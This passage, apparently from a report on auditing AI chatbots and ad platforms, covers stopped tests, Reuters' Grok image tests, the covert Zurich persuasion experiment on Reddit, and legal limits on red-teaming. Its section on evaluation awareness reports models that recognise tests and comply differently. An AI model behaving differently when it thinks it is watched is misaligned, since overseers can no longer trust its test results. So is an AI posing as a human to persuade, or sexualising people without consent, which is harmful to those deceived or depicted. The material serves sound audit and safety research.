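In another experiment, the researchers made photographs that would stereotypically appeal to men or to women 98% transparent, so users saw only a white square. When the ads targeted all US adults, the audience was still about 60% men for the "male" images and about 45% men for the "female" ones. Users could not have reacted to images they could not see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images itself.

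The job ads linked to real listings, so a person who clicked on one might have found work. The ads took up space that other ads would have filled, and the test reproduced the skew it was measuring, because men saw ads for lumberjack jobs more often than women did. But the women were no worse off than if the researchers had never bought the ads.

### Testing Meta's repair

These results are now history. In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. It built a system that adjusts advertisers' bids until the people who see a housing ad resemble the people who could have seen it. The settlement measures the remaining mismatch, which it calls variance, separately for gender and race:

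variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |group's share of eligible views − group's share of this ad's views|

Eligible views are all ad views on Meta by people in the target audience in the previous 30 days. If men had half of those views but only 40% of the views of one ad, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. The formula counts views, not people, so an ad could score a perfect zero by appearing once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

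Researchers tested Meta's ad system with six harmless ads, for things such as golf, a hair product and university courses. They ran copies of each ad in pairs, falsely declaring one in each pair to be a housing ad. This is safe because the label only makes Meta apply stricter rules. Leaving the label off a real housing ad would have been a more direct test, but Meta might have rejected the ad or, worse, delivered it unfairly.

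In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. However, outsiders can't see Meta's figures for eligible views, so the researchers estimated them from the average audience of the ads labelled as housing. The result is therefore partly circular, and shows that the system makes audiences much more alike but not that Meta chose the right target. The labelled ads also reached about 10% fewer people on average for the same budget.

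Meta said it had extended the system to job and credit ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a housing ad, about 43% of its viewers were Black. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% with no label. One ad shown to three audiences is weak evidence, but it suggests that Facebook's job ads may still have the problem Ali and colleagues found.

Harmless tests can also support legal complaints. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that Global Witness found gender stereotypes in the delivery of job ads in the Netherlands and five other countries. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this.

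Sometimes an auditor can study ads that are already running instead of creating one. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that was already advertising help for small businesses on Google. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but Google showed its ads more often to users it had labelled male. Some users had no gender label, and Corpus and Koenecke note that these people may be more likely to be poor or non-binary. Auditors could guess the missing information, but *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) shows that wrong guesses about people's race can hide a real skew.

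### Reporters who used their own photographs

A harmless ad can't show what a system would do to a picture of a particular person. In January 2026 X announced new limits on Grok, which had been producing sexualised images of women and some children without their consent. Testers needed a picture of someone to check whether Grok would still do this.

Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times* describes how nine of its reporters, six men and three women, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked it to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They also made up stories in which the people had not consented to the images, and sometimes added that the person was shy or had suffered abuse.

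| Dates in January 2026 | Requests | Sexualised images |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 17 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that they would use the image to degrade the person. Reuters could not determine why the rate fell in the second round, and with so few requests the drop may have been chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so a chatbot could clearly identify them as unacceptable. Grok's public account on X was no longer producing large numbers of such images, which suggests that the new limits worked there but not in the separate chatbot.

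The reporters had consented to be in the pictures, which removed the main wrong. Their consent made the test only slightly less realistic, since Grok's only information about who the people were and what they wanted came from the reporters. But an employee whose colleagues have all volunteered may find it hard to refuse, so an editor should let people decline in private. The reporters also sent their photographs to xAI and could not control what the company did with them.

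Children were among the victims of the original images, but no adult could properly consent to such a test on a child's behalf. Reuters also did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, which US laws on abusive AI images could cover, so the test can't show whether Grok would have produced them. Most of the subjects were men, while most of the public anger had been about images of women. If Grok treats photographs of men and women differently, the overall rate could be misleading.

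### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. To find out how persuasive AI would be when people didn't know they were reading it, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies without telling anyone there.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the team's accounts posted between November 2024 and March 2025. Some replies were generic. Others used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from earlier posts. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software wrote sixteen replies, another model chose the best, and an account posted it after a random delay. The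 main models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all now long out of date.

The accounts also posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and found claims of some personal identity in 43% of them.

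The researchers told the moderators that revealing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". They said that people on this forum ask for opposing arguments, and that they had checked every comment for harm. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but thought the subject important enough to justify doing so. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, but the university called the risks minimal and said suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

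The moderators complained that the researchers had impersonated people and manipulated the forum's members without their consent. They said they were happy to help researchers who asked first, and noted that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without posting anything to it. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit was considering legal action. The university then said it was investigating and the results would remain unpublished.

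The timeline in *How Far Did They Go?* shows that the team had finished the experiment before it contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025. The members learned about it on 26 April, so neither the disclosure nor the backlash came in time to protect anyone. The paper's abstract contradicts this timeline by saying that the backlash halted the experiment.

The moderators had the better argument. Checking each comment could catch an insult or dangerous advice, but it could not make the deception harmless. A rape survivor who had confided in another survivor would reasonably be upset to learn that the other was software. The deception also harmed members who received no replies, because they now had a reason to wonder whether the people they talked to were real.

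The results were also less informative than they sounded. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the AI was three to six times more persuasive than humans. A delta shows that someone said they had changed their mind, but not whether they still thought so a week later. Members also asked how the researchers knew that their AI had been debating people and not other bots.

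### Studying persuasion with consent

A later study casts doubt on the claim that consent was impossible. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 US voters to use a chatbot the researchers had built. The participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, but not what the chatbot would try to persuade them of. For eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

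Covert persuasion moved one group's opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36, about ten times as much. Part of the reason for the gap is that 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics.

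Velez and colleagues accept that the warning may have made participants more sceptical. The participants also knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the study can't show what happens when AI poses as a human. A private forum of volunteers, told at the start that some members might be bots, would come closer to answering the Zurich question without deceiving anyone who had not agreed to it.

Researchers who expose people to false claims can also correct those claims promptly. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warned participants beforehand that some information might be inaccurate, and gave everyone the AI had tried to mislead a corrective debriefing before they left.

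### Ads that had already run

Auditors can avoid exposing anyone to new material by studying what a platform has already shown. Meta's Ad Library is a public database of ads from Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026, WIRED's *Meta Ran Ads That Contained AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reported on more than 50 ads, spanning nine months, that the Tech Transparency Project had found there. The project's *Broken Promises*, published on 8 September, raised the total to 332. Ads kept appearing for months, but each ad whose dates the report gives ran for only a few days.

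Platforms say that checks after publication catch what the first review misses, and these records offer some evidence of how well this works. Meta had removed about half of the ads before the group alerted it, so the later checks caught some. But after Meta deleted the rest, dozens more ads with child abuse imagery ran in the following days.

The group also reported 129 ads while they were running, through the ordinary user reporting form. Meta took at least a week to review them, then said that 73 did not break its rules and the other 56 were already gone. One ad with a photograph of a real child had reached only four people in the EU when the group reported it on its first day. Another 330 saw it before Meta removed it. User reports are supposed to be one of the later checks, but here they mostly failed, even when the violation was extreme.

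Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* used similar records to check whether Meta had acted on earlier warnings about nudifiers, which are apps that undress people in photographs. At least 5,909 of the ads promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta.

An outside observer sees only what the platform keeps public. Meta's library keeps ads for a year if they ran in the EU or UK, but most US ads disappear as soon as they stop running. Of the 332 ads, 262 also ran in the US, where nobody outside Meta knows how many people saw them. The known audience of about 36,000 in the EU and UK is therefore a minimum. A legal right to platform data could fill some of these gaps. For 113 of the removed ads, Meta had cited rules about adults or given only a generic reason, so its own count of child abuse ads may have been too low.

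Observation's greatest weakness is still that it finds harm only after it happens. An observer who finds child abuse imagery also has to report it, even though the platform's response will change what they are observing. The Tech Transparency Project sent every ad to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that processes evidence of online child abuse. It would have been indefensible to leave the ads running to see how long Meta took to find them.

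### Conversations that users share

Chatbot conversations are private, so they have no equivalent of the Ad Library, but users can donate them as saved transcripts or screen recordings. Similarly, Angelina Wang and her colleagues collected answers that 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users copied from their own accounts, though the researchers had written the questions. Ordinary conversations also show what people ask on their own.

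Velez and colleagues collected 202,521 conversations during their experiment, with the participants' consent. These came from the researchers' own chatbot, so they can't show how ChatGPT or Gemini behaves, but such records can show how often a topic comes up. Only 0.74% of the conversations were about the 2026 US midterm elections, and abortion came up in 0.04%.

A persona test can't produce figures like these, because the tester decides what to talk about. Suppose an audit finds that a chatbot gives harmful answers to 40% of questions about eating disorders. The number of harmful answers that real users receive also depends on how many such questions they ask:

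harmful answers = all questions × share about eating disorders × failure rate

Donated conversations can supply the second figure, and sometimes a more realistic estimate of the third. The accuracy of both depends on who donates. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Participants were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters overall, and they earned money for holding at least ten conversations a week. As with other shared records, people are likely to withhold conversations about the most private subjects, which may be the ones a safety auditor most needs.

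Donors can't consent for other people who appear in their records. A transcript may describe a friend's illness, and a screen recording may capture messages from other people. Donors should be able to delete this material before sending anything, even though some will also delete evidence the auditor wanted.

A conversation may also show that the user is in danger. Velez and colleagues set up instant alerts for unsafe exchanges so their team could respond. That works if the auditor receives conversations as they happen. If a user donates six months of old chats, the auditor could discover a crisis too late to help.

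### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Harm that remains | Realism | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless ads | Takes space from other ads | Real delivery to real users | How the platform treats harmful ads |
| Consenting subjects | Distress or loss of control over images | Real product, invented requests | People who can't consent |
| Secret experiment | Deception and lost trust | Real debates with unsuspecting people | Whether opinions really changed |
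| Ad library | None added, but victims already exist | Real ads and real viewers | Ads the platform blocked or no longer displays |
| Donated conversations | Loss of privacy, including other people's | Real use by unusual volunteers | People who decline to share |

The Zurich experiment was the most realistic test of persuasion here, but it was wrong because its realism depended on people not knowing about it. The other designs are more useful when combined. Public complaints first showed that Grok was sexualising real people, and the reporters' test then measured how often it did so under known conditions. Ad records could show auditors which kinds of ad get past a platform's review, helping them write better test ads that they then withdraw.

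A new product has no complaints or records of use, so an auditor who relied on observation would have to wait until it had hurt someone. But adults who volunteer their own photographs could test a new image generator the day it launches.

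## What a test that stops early leaves unmeasured

An auditor who stops before anyone gets hurt can't find out how many people the failure would have hurt. To see what is missing, it helps to treat a harm as a chain of events, each of which has to happen before the next one can:

1. Someone makes a request or submits an item.
2. It passes the system's first check.
3. The system releases it.
4. It survives any later checks.
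5. It reaches people.
6. It affects them.

In a withdrawn test, the auditor supplies link 1, measures link 2 and breaks the chain before link 3. A persona test goes a little further because the chatbot releases its reply, but only to a tester who expects it. Neither test measures how often real people start the chain. Global Witness, for example, could not learn how many people in Brazil were trying to place similar ads.

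### Forty views or forty thousand

Here is an invented example. An auditor submits 20 ads for a fake cancer cure, and the platform approves 16 of them, so the approval rate, *a*, is 16/20 = 0.8. Let *V* be the mean number of views an approved ad gets before the platform removes it. Then:

expected views per submitted ad = *a* × *V*

If the platform's later checks are quick and *V* is 50, each submitted ad gets 0.8 × 50 = 40 views on average. If the ads stay up for weeks and *V* is 50,000, the average is 40,000. The auditor deleted all the approved ads before they ran, so the test gives 0.8 in both cases and doesn't measure *V*.

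Submitting more ads wouldn't help much. With 16 approvals out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the approval rate runs from about 56% to 94%. A larger test would narrow that range, but the expected views vary by less than a factor of two across it, while uncertainty about *V* changes them by a factor of a thousand.

Approval rates are also a poor way to rank platforms. Suppose one platform approves 80% of the fake cure ads and removes each after 50 views, while another approves only 10% but leaves each up for 50,000 views. Submitted ads would average 40 views on the first platform and 5,000 on the second, or 125 times as many.

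Real figures for *V* are scarce and vary widely. The Tech Transparency Project found ads with AI-generated child abuse imagery that had reached an average of roughly 100 people each in the EU and UK, whereas Global Witness's harmless election ad got 12,000 impressions on TikTok in under an hour. Neither number is a reliable estimate for a different kind of ad.

### What a clean result is worth

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. If a system fails at a rate *p*, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

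(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials with no failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A chatbot that gave harmful answers 26% of the time would still give none in about one of every 20 ten-trial tests. When the number of trials, *n*, is more than about 30, 3/*n* gives nearly the same limit and is easier to calculate.

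Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials, and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients came to no harm. They also show that a small trial in which no one is harmed can answer a rough question. Up to 31% of patients given an initial dose of the cancer drug cisplatin suffer permanent hearing loss. If seven patients also took a protective treatment and none lost their hearing, doctors could conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment was below 31%. Similarly, ten trials without a failure are good evidence that a chatbot no longer fails half the time, but very weak evidence that it is safe for children.

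The formula also assumes that a recorded zero means no harm occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and for how long. A grader who doesn't notice subtle encouragement to skip meals will record no harm, and a 20-minute conversation can't reveal a problem that develops over a month.

Independent trials are hard to achieve. If one moderator reviews all 20 ads, as TikTok said had happened with the 16 in Ireland, the effective number of trials is much closer to one. The ads also have to represent the ads the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. YouTube rejected all 20 false election ads in the 2022 US test, which by the formula puts its failure rate at 14% or less, yet it approved every ad in a similar set in Brazil. The 14% limit applies only to ads like those 20 submitted in the US.

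Chatbots' answers are also inconsistent, which further weakens a clean result. In the McGill audit, 27% of combinations gave mixed results. Some products are much less consistent than others. When Wang and colleagues repeated questions on the public websites, two answers from Claude Opus 4.6 were both right or both wrong 97.8% of the time, compared with 90.9% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Sixty trials without a harmful answer are also compatible with a failure rate of 5%. At that rate, a user who kept trying and made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

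Product changes reduce the number of trials that count. If a company updates its chatbot halfway through 60 clean trials, only 30 of them tested the current version, and the limit for that version rises from 5% to nearly 10%. Older results are even less reliable. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated sock-puppet studies after three years and got significantly different results. Small changes to the simulated users, such as slightly different interests, could also alter the findings, so a different result doesn't prove that TikTok changed its algorithm.

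### Accounts without a past

Even many independent trials may not represent real use, because auditors mostly use new accounts. They can give an account some history, but the platform may not treat it as they intend. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* examined account data obtained under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and found that TikTok may have ignored the test accounts' deliberate actions in some tests. Other auditors could request the same kind of data to check whether a platform has registered the history they tried to create.

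Audits with real people capture real histories, but Morosini and colleagues point out that they are hard to scale and that a researcher can't give the same person a different past for comparison. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that automated accounts show what an algorithm does by default, before a user's own activity obscures it. A new account is therefore a good way to find out what a platform shows a 13-year-old on her first day, but it reveals little about what she sees after two years.

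Sometimes an auditor can choose a question that doesn't depend on a user's history. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) is an 11-month study of r/popular, a Reddit feed of trending posts that is available to everyone, so it didn't need sock puppets. This approach wouldn't work for a chatbot that remembers its users, because there is no shared version to study.

### Offenders who adapt

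An auditor wants a clear result from an ad, whereas an offender wants the ad to run and will reword it or open another account if the platform rejects it. If each version of an ad has a 10% chance of approval, an offender who submits ten versions has about a 65% chance of getting at least one approved, assuming the decisions are independent.

An offender's repeated attempts probably aren't independent. The offender may learn from each rejection, which would raise the chance of approval, but the platform may ban the account after the third attempt, which would lower it. Some offenders are also careless and reuse pictures that the platform already recognises. An auditor's approval rate could therefore be too high or too low for real offenders.

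A company's adaptation matters more when an auditor repeats a test. If the company has seen the earlier ads, it can lower the approval rate by blocking those ads, without improving its review in general. Auditors should write new ads for each round and keep some of them unpublished.

### What the material does to people

Even if the auditor knew that each fake-cure ad would get 40,000 views, that wouldn't show how many people would stop their cancer treatment. Simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones in measuring this, even for a company with full access to its own model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which a version of the model without safeguards ran an influence campaign. The model scored within the range that the company associates with harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly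 because the campaign's targets were simulated and partly because the test appeared too easy to measure the model's full ability.

A message can reach a large audience and have little effect. In the eight-week study by Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion barely changed people's opinions about basic income, so a political ad with 40,000 views might change almost nobody's mind. But the average effect is the wrong measure for a description of a suicide method, because it could kill one reader in 40,000 and leave the rest unharmed.

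### When the model recognises the test

A language model may respond differently if it recognises that it is being tested, as people often do when they know researchers are watching. Researchers call this ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. It could affect the results even for the links that a stopped test does measure.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asked which were tests. It scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Those models are now several releases old, so current ones can probably do better.

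This shows that the models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they consider the possibility unprompted or change their behaviour in response. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both could identify tests when asked.

Many tests in such studies look like exams, which makes them easy to spot. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) varied the prompts' format and context separately. The best open model then scored only 62%, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 64% to 49%, no better than guessing. A persona with a teenager's spelling and changes of subject should therefore be harder to detect than one who asks 30 tidy questions about self-harm.

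Realism may not be enough to keep a model from treating a conversation as a test. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and found that Claude had represented a long simulated emotional-support conversation as a graded test, although nothing in it mentioned grading. The conversation closely resembled the persona tests that outside auditors run. But Anthropic was examining transcripts it had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model, so the example can't show how often this happens.

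The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, adjusted the internal activity of several open models to make them more or less aware of being tested, which significantly changed how safely they behaved, though the effect differed between models. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported more covert harmful behaviour when this awareness was removed and less when it was added. These experiments may overstate the role of awareness, because Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found that recognising a test and refusing a request share some internal mechanisms, so adjusting one can directly alter the other. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study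 by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap above 1%, meaning that most complied about equally often in the settings compared.

A model that recognises a test does not always behave better, so a harmful answer in a test could be one that a real user would not have received. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of the open model Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took a request as a test of whether it could follow instructions than when it took the request as a test of its boundaries. Anthropic also found cases in which Claude internally represented a situation as a fake one designed to see whether it would refuse, and complied anyway.

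Reading what a model writes can't reliably rule out that it recognised the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared six open models' internal signs of recognising a test with what the models wrote, and found almost no relationship. They also describe an outside evaluator who declined to assess one leading model because it so often said it was being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said this significantly more often than earlier models did. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators now need access to models' internals to detect when models recognise a test without saying so.

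An auditor with an ordinary account has no such access, but could use the method of Li and colleagues. The auditor would mix the test transcripts with conversations donated by real users, show them to the same model in a separate session, and ask which are tests. If the model can't tell them apart, recognition probably doesn't explain the audit's results. If it can, the auditor should make the persona more convincing and try again. This check covers only the model, and a company that has identified the tester's account could still treat that account differently.

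### What a stopped test can prove

A stopped test can still be worth running, even though it leaves so much unmeasured. For example, inspectors who check whether shops sell alcohol to children send in a 17-year-old to buy a bottle of beer, then take the bottle away. If the shop sells it to her, it has broken the law, and the inspectors don't need to know how much she would have drunk.

A test of an AI system that stops early can work the same way. If TikTok approves an obviously political ad, which its rules forbid, its review has failed even if the ad never runs. One clear failure disproves the claim that a safeguard always works, though no number of trials without a failure could prove it.

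Small tests are also much more informative when they find many failures. If all *n* trials fail, then by the same reasoning as before, the failure rate is at least 0.05^(1/*n*). Facebook approved all 12 hateful ads in the Ethiopian test. If it judged each ad separately, its failure rate for ads like those is at least 78% by this estimate.

Auditors can test numerical promises too. Suppose a company says that its review catches 95% of ads for fake medicines. If that were true, four or more of 20 such ads would get through only about 1.6% of the time. An auditor who got four approved would have good reason to question the company's figure, and 16 approvals would show beyond reasonable doubt that it was wrong.

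The wording of a company's promise determines where an auditor can stop. A test withdrawn before publication can disprove "we check every ad before it runs", but not "we remove harmful ads within a day", which concerns ads already published. CCDH could not stop at the chatbot's reply, because OpenAI had also promised to alert parents. Auditors should write down the company's exact promise before they begin, and continue the test until just past the safeguard it describes.

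A test that stops early may give a regulator all the evidence it needs to decide whether a company kept its promise. A regulator deciding how large a fine should be, or which of two platforms to investigate first, also needs to know how many people saw the harmful material. The platform already has those figures, and a stopped test can give the regulator a reason to ask for them, so an outside auditor shouldn't expose thousands of people to a dangerous ad to estimate them.

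Comparing products takes more care than showing that one of them failed. Wang and colleagues ranked seven chatbots by their scores through the developer interface and again by their scores on the public websites. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the developer interface but worse on the website. An auditor who wants to say that one public chatbot is safer than another therefore has to test the public versions of both.

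The table below gives the least demanding test that could support each kind of claim.

| Claim | Weakest test that supports it |
|---|---|
| This safeguard can fail | One clear failure in a stopped test |
| The first check usually misses material like this | A withdrawn test with a dozen or more separate items, nearly all approved |
| The failure rate for requests like these is below about 5% | 60 independent trials of one version, with no failures |
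| One public chatbot is safer than another | The same requests, repeated on both public products over the same period |
| The system treats two groups of users differently | Many paired accounts that differ only in the trait under test |
| Later checks remove harmful ads quickly | The platform's records of when ads ran and when it removed them, including ads that outsiders found |
| Harmful ads reach many people | View counts from a public ad library or the platform |
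| Ordinary users often get harmful answers | Conversations from a representative sample of users |
| The material changes what people believe or do | An experiment that randomly assigns consenting participants to see it or not |

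## Terms of service, computer-access law and illegal content

An auditor who opens a fake account to test a chatbot could face three legal problems. She has probably broken her contract with the company, which can close the account or sue her. The company or a prosecutor might argue that she accessed its computers without permission. If the chatbot gives her material that is a crime to possess, she may be guilty of that crime even if the company invited her to run the test.

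### What the contracts forbid

A tester's contract with an AI company is the terms of service, which every user accepts when opening an account. AI companies usually add a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. Breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, as *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains, so the company can close the account or take legal action.

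OpenAI has the plainest ban on outside testing. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" in the same list as terrorism and weapons development. Both clauses also appear in a copy from October 2025, so the ban is at least a year old.

The policy does not define safety testing. It allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", so a researcher may presumably score ChatGPT on school mathematics. But CCDH's tests with invented 13-year-olds and GAO's with would-be bombers were unsolicited safety tests in any ordinary sense. A test for social bias or flattery could count as either model evaluation or safety testing. OpenAI may grant "specific partners" an exception after considering who they are, what they plan and what safeguards they will use.

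The other companies mostly ban methods rather than testing itself. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its safety rules, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids bypassing safety filters. SpaceXSI, the maker of Grok, formerly called xAI, goes further in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) by banning "adversarial prompting", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any difficult question. An older version of the policy exempted anyone with the company's "official blessing", but testers now need written consent.

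Meta's *Terms of Service* for Facebook don't mention safety testing, but they require each user to have only one account and to open it under the name they use in everyday life. Every sock-puppet account on Facebook therefore breaks these terms.

| Company | Main obstacle for an auditor | Who may be excused |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No unsolicited safety testing or circumvention of safeguards | Approved partners, case by case |
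| Anthropic | No jailbreaking, and no extra accounts to avoid guardrails | Testers with prior authorisation |
| Google | No circumvention of safety filters | Possibly those with educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or whose work has large public benefits |
| SpaceXSI | No jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or unauthorised bots | An official red team, or testers with written consent |
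| Meta | No false names, second accounts or unauthorised automated collection | Those with Meta's permission, for automated collection |

Google's exception looks the most generous because it doesn't clearly require researchers to ask first. But Google says only that it "may" make exceptions, so a researcher could find out that she doesn't qualify only when she loses access to her account.

An auditor who used Claude to run sock-puppet accounts on X, much as Morosini and colleagues used GPT-4o, would break both X's rules and Anthropic's. Anthropic forbids using Claude to get around another platform's terms or to make people think a bot is human.

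*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five banned some form of platform abuse, which often included breaching guardrails. The researchers concluded that independent work on how easily guardrails fail would be "prohibited despite its importance". They also found it hard to tell which of Google's several policies applied to Gemini. OpenAI required its own approval for national security work, but the researchers found no link for requesting it. They propose a standard addendum that would expressly allow genuine research with ethical oversight.

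Companies also rewrite these documents often. OpenAI and SpaceXSI have both issued new versions since that comparison, so an auditor should save a dated copy of the terms on the day she starts.

### What happens to an auditor who breaks them

The usual penalty is losing access. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes developers limiting how many requests a user can send or banning the account. GAO lost an undercover account this way.

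A ban can affect more than the test. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it began sorting developers' requests by risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If it continues, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. A university team that shares an account with other departments could cut them all off. Google sends notices first, but according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's entire Google account, which could hold years of email. Auditors should use accounts set up only for testing.

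SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) allow the company to close an account without notice. Users must cover the company's legal fees and losses from any breach, as far as the law permits. Disputes normally go to a court in one of two Texas counties, although Europeans have some separate terms. Testing Grok inside X falls under X's terms of service instead.

Platforms have blocked researchers even when real users were helping with the research. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers from Cybersecurity for Democracy, who had built a browser extension that let volunteers share the political ads they saw. Facebook said a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required it to do so. An FTC official replied publicly that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

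Companies can also sue for breach of contract, but they generally have to show what the breach cost them. A few hundred test conversations with a chatbot would cost a company very little. Large claims for damages arise when a company blames an auditor's published findings for driving away its customers.

### Why companies want these rules

Companies have reason to be suspicious of people who say they are doing research. In 2014 an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, collected data through a personality quiz on Facebook and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Scammers also depend on fake accounts, so a platform that allowed them whenever someone claimed to be doing research would make fraud easier.

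Attackers also pose as testers. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to break into organisations' computers. The hackers had told Claude they worked for a security firm and were doing defensive testing. A company that sees only the conversation may be unable to tell GAO's investigators from the people they were imitating.

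Another concern is that competitors could use a large set of difficult prompts with graded replies to train their own chatbots. OpenAI forbids supplying scores or rankings of its outputs for that purpose, even if they come from an evaluation. Meta's Cannes project, in which contractors posed as minors, shows that competitors test one another's products under false identities.

These are good arguments for checking who testers are and what they do with the results, but much weaker ones for banning every test the company did not request. A hacker will ignore a usage policy, so the company has to rely on detecting the attack. The policy mainly deters people who worry about breaking contracts, such as researchers at universities with legal departments.

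A company needs a clear rule so that it can close an attacker's account without debating motives. But it could keep the rule and still excuse a tester who later produces a dated plan and shows that she stopped at the first clear failure.

### Authorised access in US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime, among other things, to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. Companies can also sue under it, usually by showing at least $5,000 in losses within a year. If authorisation depended on a website's terms of service, lying to a chatbot about your age could be a federal crime.

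In 2016, Christian Sandvig and other researchers challenged the reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that makes it a crime to break a website's terms of service. The researchers still in the case by 2020 wanted to test job sites for race and gender discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), John Bates, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. He then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution.

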